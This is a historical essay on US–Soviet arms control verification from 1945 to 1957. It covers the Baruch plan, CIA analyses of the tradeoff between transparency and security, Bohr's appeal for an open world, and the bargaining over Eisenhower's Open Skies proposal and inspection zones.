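# Open and closed societies in Cold War arms control verification, and what the record suggests for US–China talks on computing power

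## What each side could learn about the other, 1945–1954

Arms control verification means judging whether states keep to the weapons limits they have accepted. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for decades during the Cold War about how much inspection an agreement needed, and their unequal openness underlay the dispute. The United States was an open society whose press, legislature and markets revealed a great deal about its forces and industry, while the Soviet Union was a closed society whose government withheld such information and restricted travel. A Soviet official in Washington could therefore learn much by reading and shopping, but an American official in Moscow could learn little without spies or some right of inspection.

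The arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union began with the atomic bomb. The United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945 and for four years was the only country that had any. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership set up a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria with practically unlimited authority over the Soviet bomb project, according to a history published by the Wilson Center. The first Soviet test came on 29 August 1949. That summer the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had estimated that it would most probably come in mid-1953. The United States learned of the test because an Air Force plane picked up radioactive dust over the Pacific. President Harry Truman ordered a policy review in January 1950, and the resulting report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), urged a large military build-up. By the end of 1953 both countries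 had set off thermonuclear explosions.

### The vocabulary of verification

Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing. Verification means using that information to judge whether the state is keeping an agreement. Unilateral monitoring, such as detecting the dust over the Pacific, relies on spies, instruments or published sources and does not need the other side's cooperation. A state's legibility is how much outsiders can learn about it without its consent. Where legibility is low, a treaty partner may ask for on-site inspection, a visit by foreign inspectors to a place on the other party's territory. Inspectors usually start from a declaration, the party's own statement of what it holds and where.

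In January 1960 Nikita Khrushchev, by then the Soviet leader, announced that his armed forces numbered 3,623,000. American analysts rechecked their own evidence and concluded, in *Strength of the Armed Forces of the USSR* (1960), that the figure was substantially correct. No treaty was at stake, but comparing a declaration with monitoring in this way would have been central to verifying a treaty limit on troops.

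Inspectors also pick up collateral information, which is anything they learn beyond what the agreement covers, such as the state of the roads or the skill of the mechanics. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *The politics of verification* pointed out that arms control monitoring uses the same methods as military intelligence, and that the same data can prove compliance to one government office and help another aim missiles. Access that shows compliance can also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit, which scholars now call the transparency-security tradeoff.

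### What was free for the asking

The United States published the size of its armed forces. The Department of Defense's *Semiannual Report of the Secretary of Defense* listed 3,302,000 people in the services at the start of the fiscal year and 3,181,000 on 31 December 1954, with 1,326,000 of them in the Army. The nearest public equivalent for the Soviet forces was a Western estimate. In *NATO the first five years 1949-1954*, Lord Ismay, the alliance's first secretary general, gave an estimate of 175 Soviet divisions, roughly constant since 1947, of which 65 were tank or mechanised divisions. The number of divisions is also a poor guide to the number of soldiers, and the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in 1982 that only about a third of those divisions had been at full strength. Western planners nevertheless used the figure of 175 for years because nobody outside the Soviet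 Union could correct it.

Congressional hearings made public much of the reasoning behind the American figures. Officers seeking money had to tell committees what they lacked and what they planned to buy, and much of that testimony was published. In 1949 admirals and Air Force generals argued publicly before the House Armed Services Committee about the B-36, the bomber meant to carry atomic bombs to the Soviet Union, including whether it could get past enemy fighters. The Soviet budget gave a single total for defence, and the legislature that approved it held no comparable hearings.

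Manufacturers advertised their military aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine (1952) carried in its January issue a page from the Glenn L. Martin Company of Baltimore, which listed among its current products the Navy's P5M-1 Marlin seaplane and the Air Force's B-57A Canberra, a "night intruder" bomber. It added that the Marlin was for anti-submarine work and that the Navy was studying plans for a jet-powered flying boat with swept wings. A foreign attaché who read the page learned which firm built which aircraft, for which service and for what purpose, and something of what might come next, but not how fast the aircraft flew or how they were made. The government had gone further with the atomic bomb. Within a week of Hiroshima it released Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a general account of the wartime project, and a Russian translation appeared in 1946.

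Glavlit, the Soviet state censor, reviewed everything in print. A decree of June 1947 set heavy prison terms for disclosing state secrets, and the accompanying list of secrets included ordinary economic information as well as military matters. The government published no general statistical yearbook between the late 1930s and 1956. When it announced the results of its economic plans, it tended to give percentages of earlier totals that it had not published, so an outsider might read that output of a metal had risen by a tenth without knowing how much was produced. Western economists had to estimate Soviet steel or aircraft production from fragmentary evidence.

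Maps show the contrast most sharply, since bomber crews need to know where things are. In *Soviet-Bloc Intelligence Activities*, the Federal Bureau of Investigation described how two Soviet officials went to Minneapolis in October 1953 and bought fifteen aerial photographs of the city and neighbouring St Paul. That autumn two others travelled through Missouri and Texas and obtained aerial maps of Dallas. All of this was legal, and the bureau noted that such pictures were sold commercially. It estimated that the Soviets had collected dozens in total, and judged the result as good as if Soviet aircraft had flown over the country.

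This last claim needs discounting because the bureau had a case to make. Its text dates from May 1960, when Moscow was exploiting its recent downing of an American reconnaissance plane. The copy in CIA files, *Expose of Soviet Espionage* (1960), openly contrasts American restraint with the Soviet handling of "the plane incident". A photograph of downtown Minneapolis also reveals less than a recent picture of a bomber base. But the text gives months and places for the purchases, which makes them hard to dismiss.

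An American who bought a map in a Moscow bookshop got one that was deliberately wrong. Viktor Yashchenko, the head of the Soviet mapping administration, admitted to the newspaper *Izvestia* in September 1988 that the makers of public maps had been moving roads and rivers and rotating city districts since the late 1930s, when the secret police took charge of cartography. The tourist map of Moscow showed little accurately beyond the city's outline. Mapmakers also left some places out altogether. Sarov, the town where Soviet physicists designed their first atomic bomb, disappeared from public maps after the laboratory moved in. The false maps misled Soviet citizens too, and Yashchenko's admission was partly an apology to them.

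Foreigners who travelled would have been able to correct the maps, so the Soviet authorities restricted travel. From 1948, foreign diplomats could move freely only within about fifty kilometres of Moscow. They had to register longer journeys in advance, and large regions remained closed to all foreigners. The United States placed no such limits on Soviet diplomats until 1952, when it responded by setting its own travel radius. Even then, they could go farther if they gave notice.

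By 1954 the inequality alarmed senior American officials. In November the heads of the intelligence services, writing as the Intelligence Advisory Committee (1954), told the White House that there were "serious gaps" in what they knew about the Soviet bloc. They found it especially hard to judge whether Moscow could launch a nuclear attack and whether they would see one coming. President Dwight Eisenhower had heard in July 1953 of a new Soviet bomber with an estimated range of 6,000 miles. *Ike and his Spies in the Sky* (Haight, 2009) recounts that in late 1954 he told the service chiefs that the country had reason, for the first time, to be frightened for its safety, because an enemy with the new weapons could knock it out within thirty days. His fear of surprise attack motivated his 1955 offer of mutual aerial inspection.

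### American attempts to publish less

The United States could reduce any advantage its openness gave the other side by sharing less information. A June 1954 report in the CIA's files cited a recent increase in the collection of strategic information by Soviet bloc representatives. It recommended reviving a Commerce Department programme for the "voluntary protection of technical information" and creating a committee under the department to oversee the exchange of publications with foreign countries. Because of their deadline, the drafters did not formally clear the first proposal with Commerce.

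The department opened an Office of Strategic Information that November. The office asked businesses, editors and scientific societies to be cautious about publishing unclassified information that was harmless on its own but might help a hostile reader when combined. It also tried to ensure that the United States got something in return for the journals and reports it sent east. It had no power to compel anyone. Journalists disliked it from the start, and a House subcommittee under John Moss, a Californian who focused on government secrecy, attacked it as indirect censorship. The department closed it in 1957.

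Travel was easier to control. On 3 January 1955 the State Department closed about 27 per cent of American territory to Soviet citizens, close to the roughly 30 per cent of Soviet territory that Moscow kept closed to Americans. Washington presented the closure as reciprocal and said it would reconsider if Moscow relaxed its own rules. But the restrictions hindered Americans more. A Soviet attaché barred from a Midwestern county could still write to its chamber of commerce or send for its newspaper, while an American barred from a Soviet province had no similar alternative. The American government could restrict travel as the Soviet Union did, but it could not restrict what its citizens said to the same degree without becoming a different kind of government.

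### Controls first or prohibition first

The inequality shaped the first negotiation on nuclear weapons before either side had thought much about verification. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to speak for the United States at the United Nations, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would take charge of all phases of the development and use of atomic energy worldwide and carry out inspections. The plan would come into force in stages, and the United States would yield national control only "to the extent required" by each stage. The United States would therefore keep its bombs until a working system of control existed.

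Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order in reply. He called for a convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing stocks within three months. Measures to ensure that states complied would come afterward.

Each plan's sequence of steps protected the side that proposed it. Under Baruch's plan, foreign officials would have surveyed Soviet uranium deposits and industrial sites while the United States still had a monopoly of the bomb. The Soviet Union would have given up secrecy, its main protection, in return for a promise about later stages. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs and then relied on the word of a government whose territory it could not observe. The United States also faced a greater risk that a broken promise would go undetected. An American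 administration that kept a secret stock of bombs would have had to hide it from Congress and the newspapers, both of which Soviet diplomats followed, while the Soviet Union had no comparable institutions from which Washington could learn of a violation.

According to SIPRI, the Americans considered a promise to disarm without adequate control an empty gesture, while the Soviet side considered verification without disarmament close to espionage. The institute thought both sides were sincere and attributed the difference to the two countries' history, culture and society. That may be so, but their interests alone would have led them to the same positions. In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had secrecy, and each wanted the other to give up its advantage first.

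Neither position was completely rigid. In 1947 the Soviet Union described an International Control Commission with extensive powers to inspect, but it presented the commission as a development of Gromyko's proposal and still demanded that the weapons be given up first. The dispute continued for many years after the Baruch plan. In the late 1950s Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet ambassador, compared the Western approach to arguing about whether to keep a bearskin in the refrigerator or in moth-balls while the bear was still in the woods. SIPRI imagined an American delegate replying that one ought to find out whether the skin will keep before going to the trouble of shooting the bear. In 1961 Valerian Zorin, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, still said that his government favoured strict control over disarmament but was "resolutely opposed" to control over armaments. Inspectors could watch a state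 destroy weapons but could not count those that remained, so the offer lost most of its value for a government that had no other way to count them.

Both governments at times made proposals that they knew the other would refuse, a practice SIPRI called "onus-shifting", borrowing a historian's term. American papers from early 1951 show officials planning for a Soviet refusal while also worrying about what would happen if Moscow accepted.

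### The CIA's estimate of 1951 and the review of 1954

On 3 March 1951 Frank Nash, an American delegate at the United Nations, answered a Soviet claim that the Western powers had twice as many men under arms as the Soviet Union. He said that if Moscow believed this, it should let international inspectors check. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Challenges Soviet To Allow Arms Inspection*, he pointed to a plan, already approved by most members of the United Nations, for states to take a census of their forces and submit it to verification.

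The challenge made good publicity, but the government had not worked out whether it could accept its own proposal. On 15 March officials of the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) agreed to order a study. In *Formulation of a Basis for U.S. Positions*, Tufts and Lalor (1951) passed on instructions for it to explore the inspection "which we would require and which we would permit". The public challenge had treated these two standards as one. The study was also to produce positions that the United States could accept if the Soviet side agreed to them, and that would have propaganda value if the Soviet side refused.

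The CIA was given the intelligence side of the problem. Its special estimate, *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*, assumed a continuing, phased exchange of information covering all forces and weapons of both countries, including atomic weapons. The estimate focused on which side would learn more that was useful in a war, rather than on whether inspection would catch Soviet cheating.

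They began by stating that they were convinced the Soviet Union would enter and carry out any such agreement in bad faith. They still concluded that the United States would probably gain more in the early phases, because the Soviet Union already knew much more about the United States than the United States knew about it. If both sides disclosed the number and location of their divisions, the Pentagon would get information it had never had. The Soviet general staff would get information it could largely have put together from newspapers, because American society was so open.

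This advantage would not last. The CIA warned that after the initial stages, the phases would become harder to arrange and there would be a growing danger that the Soviet side would get the more valuable information. The United States published mostly information about quantity but guarded information about quality, meaning research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons. The analysts described these as the measure of American technological superiority. The United States therefore had more to lose once inspection moved from quantity to quality.

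The analysts therefore recommended that the least sensitive information come first. Research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons should stay out of the census. Inspectors should be as free as possible to verify numbers, types and sizes, but should not examine technical specifications or performance. Each step should happen in both countries at the same time, so that neither could collect the other's information and then withdraw. The analysts accepted that the limits on inspectors in America would also apply in the Soviet Union, and that the United States would therefore go without intelligence it badly wanted.

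The CIA's analysts described the underlying conflict in the fuller discussion behind these conclusions. Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists who later built a formal model of the transparency-security tradeoff, quote that discussion at some length in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. The verification procedures were meant to compel maximum disclosure by the Soviet Union and to minimise the risk to the United States, and the CIA thought these purposes "largely contradictory". The procedures had to be the same for both countries, so more frequent and thorough inspections would leave Soviet officials fewer places to hide things but would also send Soviet inspectors deeper into American plants, and more often.

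The balance also varied by subject. Coe and Vaynman report that analysts expected detailed inspection of atomic research to let the Soviet Union "gain heavily", because they thought its own sources were limited. This is surprising, since a year earlier Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb, had confessed to passing its secrets to Moscow. Perhaps the analysts assumed that his arrest and those that followed had cut off the supply. They expected the United States to gain more from collateral information, such as living conditions, the quality of weapons, the standard of training and how well soldiers looked after their equipment. Nearly all of this would be new to an American inspector in the Soviet Union, while a Soviet inspector in the United States would see little that he could not have read about.

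The CIA designed a scheme that favoured the United States on paper, but doubted that it would work. It saw a "grave danger" that the Soviet Union would succeed in exploiting any system, and its analysts found it especially hard to see how to stop inspectors from learning in an early phase what the plan reserved for a later one. For example, an inspector who entered a hangar to count bombers would also see the shape of their wings, even if the plan reserved that information for a later phase.

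This judgement concerned an arrangement that did not exist, and the people who made it had assumed Soviet bad faith in their first line. It does not measure how much either side would have learned. They did take seriously the possibility that inspection might hurt the country demanding it, which American speeches at the United Nations did not. The idea of phases also fitted the policy that emerged. The State Department's *First Progress Report on NSC 112* (1952) records that Truman's government adopted NSC 112, a position on the regulation of armaments, on 19 July 1951. That November, the United States, Britain and France proposed at the United Nations that all armed forces and armaments be disclosed and verified in stages.

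The CIA reviewed the estimate in 1954 and again compared the advantages each side might gain from inspection in fields such as nuclear and conventional military research. Coe and Vaynman quote the review's warning that the Soviet Union would try to exploit any system of census and verification and might well succeed. The wording is almost identical to that of 1951. This may mean that Stalin's death and the hydrogen bomb had not changed the agency's view, or only that the reviewer was summarising the earlier estimate. Either way, the warning shows no sign that the agency had solved the problem of phases.

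### Niels Bohr's case for an open world

The CIA treated information as something a state loses when the other side gets it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr disagreed with this view. He had used his position with the wartime British and American bomb project to press his views about its consequences on both governments, without success. On 9 June 1950 he made his argument public in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), where he asked for free access to information about conditions and developments in every country, including weapons.

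Bohr had two reasons. The first was that governments arm against what they suspect others of doing, and they suspect the worst where they can see least. Inspecting only atomic plants would leave most of that suspicion in place, so Bohr wanted openness in all areas and held that "full mutual openness, only, can effectively promote confidence and guarantee common security". Any international authorities that might eventually be necessary would rest on this openness. He did not deny that barriers to information protected some national interests, but he wanted governments to weigh those interests against the relief of tension that openness would bring. In the University of Copenhagen's *OW25 Abstracts*, historians at a 2025 conference trace his view to his experience of physics, where scientists compete hard with one another and have still found that openness is the most efficient way to make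 progress.

Bohr's second reason, aimed at Washington, was that a country offering mutual openness would strengthen its position whatever the reply. If the others accepted, agreement on weapons would become far easier. If they refused, they would in effect admit that they doubted their own cause could withstand scrutiny, and the country that made the offer would still have won the respect of people everywhere who wanted cooperation. In terms of the CIA's comparison, the United States already bore most of the disadvantages of openness, so it might as well seek the benefits.

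Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the American bomb, knew Bohr well and wrote about him sympathetically in The New York Review of Books. By his account, Bohr knew that openness would go against the nature of the Soviet government, and so had wanted to approach Moscow while it was still an ally and before the bomb existed. By 1950 that opportunity had passed. The offer had also never been as even as the word "mutual" suggests, since the United States would only have had to extend what it already did, while the Soviet Union would have had to dismantle the way it governed.

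Bohr took a government's refusal of openness as evidence that its cause was weak. A harder objection to this is that a government may be right to keep secrets because its forces are weak. In 1950 the Soviet Union had a handful of bombs at most, while the United States had several hundred and the aircraft to deliver them. Keeping the locations of Soviet airfields and factories secret was a cheap form of defence. *NSC 68* took the opposite view of this secrecy. It held that Washington had to assume Soviet bad faith until Soviet policy clearly changed, and doubted that this could happen without a change in the Soviet system itself. On that view, the United States might hope for openness after the Cold War but could not use it to end the conflict.

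Bohr's letter got a polite reception in the West but had no effect on policy. It did not appear in Russian until October 1985, when a physics journal published it with an introduction by Suvorov (1985), *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*.

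## The Open Skies proposal and the Soviet reply, 1955–1957

In the spring of 1955, the Western powers and the Soviet Union came closer to agreeing on the order of controls and disarmament than they had been since 1946. They negotiated in London in a subcommittee of the United Nations Disarmament Commission, made up of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. On 8 March the four Western members proposed a ban on nuclear weapons and large cuts in conventional forces. No stage could begin until an international control organ reported that it could enforce that stage. The Soviet delegation replied on 19 March with its usual sequence, in which inspectors would get their full powers only after states had disarmed.

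On 10 May the Soviet delegation changed its position and accepted the Western ceilings on armed forces of between 1 and 1.5 million for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also proposed opening international control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main highways and aerodromes during the first stage of disarmament. An army preparing a surprise attack would have to move through such places, and observers there could give warning. The delegation also conceded that a determined state could evade international control and make nuclear weapons in secret, as American experts also believed.

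James Wadsworth, the American delegate, said the next day that the Soviet Union had reversed its line and was using ideas much like the West's, though its inspection plans still fell short of the minimum. A week later he said the gaps had narrowed. According to SIPRI, the United States was then suspending the talks, although the Soviet delegation wanted to continue.

The troop ceilings were part of the difficulty. According to *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1956), Washington had proposed them in 1952, confident that the Communist governments would refuse. A limit of 1.5 million, less than half the number of Americans then in uniform, would have forced the United States to abandon its overseas bases or reduce them to skeleton crews while Germany was still divided.

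Drawing on declassified American documents, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (1990) that by May 1955 the two sides were close to agreement on the central points of a treaty, but that the United States did not want one. He thinks the 1955 talks were a case of what game theorists call Deadlock, in which at least one player prefers continued arming to mutual disarmament even if nobody cheats, so inspection cannot produce a treaty. Good inspection can make a treaty possible in a Prisoners' Dilemma, where both players would rather disarm together than arm together but each fears that the other will cheat.

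### Where the plan came from

Because Eisenhower feared a surprise attack, his advisers looked for ways to observe the Soviet Union. In 1954 he appointed a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which recommended reconnaissance flights and pointed out that satellites might one day do the same work. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament, reported on 26 May 1955 that any agreement had to guard against surprise attack and that inspection would have to be done partly from the air.

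The proposal came from a group of experts whom Nelson Rockefeller, another special assistant, gathered in June at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia. The economist Walt Rostow chaired the group and later wrote a book about the episode. According to Boulden's *Open Skies* (1990), which draws on Rostow's book, the panel believed the United States was ahead in most areas of military capability but might lose its lead within five years. It therefore wanted to use the summit planned for July to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament by seeing if it would accept intrusive inspection. If Moscow refused, the United States could begin a major programme of military spending to keep its lead.

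Max Millikan, also of MIT, suggested mutual aerial inspection, an idea he had heard at an arms control session in Cambridge. The Quantico panel's report of 10 June recommended that the two countries inspect each other's military installations without limiting any weapons at first. The panel expected negotiators to design a control plan later, once they had learned from experience what inspection could do. The Baruch plan had also put controls before disarmament, but it described the disarmament that would follow, which the Quantico panel left for later.

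Lieutenant Colonel Philip Corso, a staff officer who reviewed the report, found it naive. Corso (1955), in *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, objected above all to the premise that Soviet leaders were acting from fear of American strength, which he thought could not be reconciled with the size of the Soviet, Chinese and satellite forces. He did not mention that if Soviet leaders did feel weaker, they had a strong reason to keep foreign cameras away, so a refusal would be weak evidence of whether they wanted to disarm.

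John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, also hesitated. He worried that the United States might propose something for immediate effect and regret it later. Rockefeller waited in Paris with some of the other advisers and won over Robert Anderson, the deputy secretary of defense, and Admiral Arthur Radford, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. On 19 July they recommended the plan to Eisenhower by telegram, and the next evening they met him at his villa in Geneva. Boulden writes that Dulles changed his mind because the idea offered "drama and substance" at no risk. Livingston Merchant, a diplomat who was there, recalled in a passage printed in the State Department's *July 20, 1955* (1955) that nobody argued against the plan. The serious debate was about whether Eisenhower should present it alone or as part of a general statement on disarmament. The group kept the plan secret from the rest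 of the American delegation and, apart from hints, from the British and French.

### The terms

Eisenhower made the Open Skies offer on 21 July 1955 to the leaders of the Soviet Union, Britain and France. He first said that nobody had found an inspection method that could make certain that states had eliminated their nuclear weapons, and that many past disarmament proposals had gone beyond what inspectors could check. Then, addressing the Soviet delegation, he proposed that the two countries give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" (Eisenhower, 1955, *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*). Each would also provide facilities for the other's aircraft to photograph its territory, with no limit on the number of pictures they could take and carry home to study. He called this only a beginning.

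Stassen presented a detailed outline of the plan to the subcommittee at the end of August. Under the outline, as Boulden describes it, the blueprints would list the identity, strength, command structure and location of all major land, sea and air units, including reserves and paramilitary forces, along with every military plant and installation. The two countries would exchange them in timed phases so that each received similar information at the same time, a precaution the CIA's analysts had recommended in 1951. Observers on the ground would immediately spot-check the lists. Each country would fly its own aircraft with its own cameras, with a representative of the host country on board every flight. The outline also adopted the ground control posts from the Soviet proposal of 10 May.

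On 28 July Stassen asked his colleagues to make clear that the exchange did not cover the design of nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower replied that of course it did not. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) also records an objection from William Knowland, the leader of the Senate Republicans, who imagined hundreds of Soviet aircraft on supposed inspection flights over the United States dropping nuclear bombs simultaneously. Dulles answered that the plan might need relatively few aircraft.

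### What each side stood to gain

The proposal offered both countries the same terms, but the United States stood to gain more. Air & Space Forces Magazine, a magazine for Air Force supporters, admitted this in 1956. Anyone could photograph 99 per cent of American territory by hiring a private plane, and the magazine was sure that the Soviet Union had long since done so. American photographic coverage of the Soviet Union was patchy because reconnaissance aircraft could not fly far past the border without a fight and camera balloons drifted with the wind.

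The exchange of blueprints would have been just as uneven, for the reason the CIA had given in 1951. Soviet officers could already work out much of the American list from published sources, though they would still have learned more from it about command structure and the strength of individual units.

The Soviet Union did have something to gain from flights over the United States. It had good reason to fear American bombers, and its aircraft might have seen them preparing for an attack. But the American air force kept many of the bombers that could reach Soviet cities at bases in Britain, North Africa and elsewhere. The July offer covered only the territory of the two countries, so Soviet flights would not have observed those bases.

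Target information mattered more than anything else in the exchange over Open Skies. SIPRI argues from declassified documents that by 1955 the United States had the weapons it needed to attack Soviet nuclear forces before they could be used. But its commanders were not confident that they knew where those forces were. The list of targets kept by Strategic Air Command, which ran the American long-range bombers, was growing quickly, partly because poor intelligence encouraged "creative guesswork". Aerial photographs would have replaced much of that guesswork with coordinates.

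A single photograph of a Soviet airfield would have served both reassurance and targeting. It might have shown that no bombers were massing there, which was the reassurance Eisenhower said he wanted, but that information would have been out of date within hours, and only another flight could have updated it. The photograph would also have shown the position of the runway, which would have stayed useful to American bomber crews for years.

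Dulles believed that the plan would prevent nuclear war by making surprise impossible. He told the National Security Council that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain that it could escape destruction in return. The argument is sound for a country whose bombers could still retaliate after an enemy had found all their bases. By later estimates, the United States had more than two thousand nuclear weapons in 1955, while the Soviet Union had about two hundred and few aircraft that could carry them across an ocean. Such a small force depended on concealment, because the Americans might have been able to destroy it on the ground if they located it. The photographs would therefore have made an American surprise attack easier as well as making a Soviet one harder. SIPRI concludes that with such an imbalance and no trust between the two countries, the arrangement could have been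 dangerous to the weaker party.

Aerial photographs would also have let the Americans measure Soviet military strength, which Soviet leaders benefited from having foreigners overestimate. Khrushchev's son Sergei said in a later interview that his father feared the Americans might attack sooner if they discovered how poorly defended the country was. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested a political motive as well, since the photographs would have shown the forced-labour camps and given the United States evidence to use against Moscow. That is a guess, though a reasonable one for 1955.

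### Three Soviet answers

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, chaired the session on 21 July and responded politely. Eisenhower recalled in his memoirs that Bulganin said the proposal seemed to have real merit and that the Soviet side would study it sympathetically. At the buffet afterwards, Khrushchev told Eisenhower that he did not share Bulganin's optimism.

Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet* (1955). Khrushchev said that the plan would help neither disarmament nor security and would only let both countries' intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had. He said it would leave armaments as they were and might even allow them to grow. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, speaking as a military man, agreed. Eisenhower reminded Zhukov,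 his wartime ally, that he would once have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. The two men replied that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower said that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides.

Accounts of this conversation became harsher over time. Bohlen noted that Khrushchev was polite throughout and thought the president sincere. A week later Eisenhower told the National Security Council that Khrushchev had called the plan impractical and mainly propaganda. In his memoirs, which Boulden quotes, Eisenhower wrote that Khrushchev had called it a "bald espionage plot". Bohlen's note is the earliest of the three accounts and probably the most reliable. It records Khrushchev objecting to what the flights would reveal without questioning Eisenhower's motives.

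Bulganin gave the first public answer on 4 August in a speech to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature. He said the measures would have little real effect because both countries were so vast that one could conceal anything in them. He also complained that the plan left out forces and installations in other states. Khrushchev had objected that the photographs would reveal too much, but the two men's objections can largely be reconciled. Aerial photographs could have helped bomber crews find airfields, railway junctions and factories, which are hard to hide and make good targets. The same photographs could have been of little use to inspectors, because a disarmament treaty would have had to count nuclear bombs, which could be hidden in almost any building.

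In his letter to Eisenhower of 19 September, Bulganin wrote that he had no objection in principle to exchanging military information, but he thought that all states should submit it to an international control organisation. He considered it self-evident that aerial photography should also cover forces and installations in other countries. This was a serious point because American bombers were based abroad. It was also awkward for Washington, which could not open British or French territory to inspection without asking its allies.

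Eisenhower had a heart attack before he answered Bulganin. In his brief reply of 11 October, *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (Eisenhower, 1955), he wrote that a full response would have to wait until his doctors allowed it. He hoped the two could agree on his proposal, though "not as a cure-all", and was willing to accept the Soviet ground posts along with the flights. By then the United States had also offered to extend aerial inspection to other countries, including its bases there. That met one of Bulganin's objections, but Moscow still wanted to know what disarmament would follow.

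### Aerial inspection as the last step

In the UN disarmament subcommittee in autumn 1955, Stassen placed a reservation on every position the United States had taken on levels of disarmament before Geneva, including the force ceilings that Moscow had accepted in May. SIPRI concluded that this sent the whole issue of disarmament and inspection back to the beginning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Stassen talked about Open Skies so persistently that he began to sound like a broken record. Britain and France were uneasy because their voters wanted arms reductions, and the French Communist Party, which could poll five million votes, stood to gain from anything that looked like inspection without disarmament.

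In November Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, said that his government was prepared to consider aerial photography favourably as one form of control in the final stage of an agreement that reduced armaments and prohibited atomic weapons. Both governments had admitted that nobody could verify such a prohibition, so the final stage was unlikely to arrive, and the magazine treated his conditional acceptance as a refusal. His statement still showed that Moscow's stated objection was to the timing and purpose of the flights.

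On 16 December the United Nations General Assembly asked the subcommittee to give priority to Eisenhower's and Bulganin's plans, as well as to whatever disarmament was already feasible under adequate safeguards. The vote was 56 to 7, with the Soviet bloc against. American diplomats had hoped that world opinion would press Moscow to accept Eisenhower's plan, but the resolution also put pressure on Washington. At the end of the month Khrushchev publicly attacked the plan.

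Both sides then shifted a little. In a February 1956 letter, Bulganin dropped Molotov's reference to the final stage. In March the Soviet delegation suggested that states consider aerial photography "at a specified stage", once confidence had grown, but did not say which stage. The United States offered to cut its forces to 2.5 million and proposed testing inspection in an area of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles with no sensitive military installations. Andrei Gromyko complained that the American paper dealt only with control and not with disarmament.

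By summer Gromyko was calling the flights "notorious", and the Western powers were disagreeing in public. Jules Moch, the French delegate, said that cameras would not detect well-camouflaged rocket launching platforms. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, then dropped the demand that aerial inspection be a condition for beginning disarmament, which had caused most of the trouble. Inspection could now be an integral part of disarmament instead.

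### The bargaining over zones

The Soviet Union made its first concrete offer of aerial inspection on 17 November 1956, just after Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising and Britain and France had attacked Egypt. Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower about Egypt and enclosed a declaration on disarmament. In it, the Soviet government said it was prepared to consider aerial photography in Europe up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between NATO and Warsaw Pact forces, if the states concerned agreed.

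The distance suited the Soviet Union. From the middle of the border between the two German states, 800 kilometres reaches west to about London and east almost to Brest, on the Soviet frontier. The zone would have opened to inspection most of the ground on which the armies faced each other, including the territory of the Soviet Union's allies, but only the western fringe of the Soviet Union. This would have warned both sides of a land attack, but Strategic Air Command would have learned little about bomber bases deep inside Russia.

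The American counter-offer of 9 April 1957 moved the boundaries east. The proposed European zone lay between 5 and 30 degrees east and ran from the 45th parallel to the North Pole. It began just east of Amsterdam and Lyon, leaving out Britain and most of France, and ended just west of Leningrad and Kiev. A second zone would cover Alaska and part of the Soviet Far East.

On 30 April the Soviet delegation accepted the idea of both zones but redrew them. It centred the European zone closer to the division of Germany and set its northern limit at 54 degrees. It enlarged the Far Eastern zone to cover 7,129,000 square kilometres of Soviet territory and 7,063,000 of American. The two areas were almost equal, but they made up just under a third of the Soviet Union and about three quarters of the United States, including Alaska. American officials argued that equal areas were not a fair exchange if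 the Soviet part held few military or industrial installations. They also disliked a European zone whose boundaries would confirm the division of Germany. Boulden nevertheless thinks the exchange brought agreement on an inspection system within reach. The Soviet offer was remarkable for a closed society. Less than two years after Khrushchev's flat refusal, his government was willing to let American aircraft photograph nearly a third of the country as part of an agreement that also reduced conventional forces.

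Washington was not ready to reply. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 324th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that Stassen presented his policy recommendation to the Council on 23 May and that the decision was put off to meetings later that week. Dulles had suggested starting in the Arctic, where a zone would have little political significance and both sides could gain experience. The allies also disagreed about this. A 24 July telegram from London, in CIA files, reports that the United States and Canada would have offered the Arctic zone by itself, while France strongly opposed presenting either zone alone.

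Dulles presented the joint Western offer, by far the widest yet, in person on 2 August 1957. It would open all of the continental United States, Alaska, Canada and the Soviet Union to inspection. If Moscow refused, the parties could begin with their territory north of the Arctic Circle and the Danish and Norwegian Arctic. A European zone would run from 10 degrees west to 60 degrees east, roughly from the Atlantic to the Urals, though the West would discuss a smaller one if it included part of the Soviet Union. If the Soviet Union accepted the Arctic zone, it would also have to accept one in Europe.

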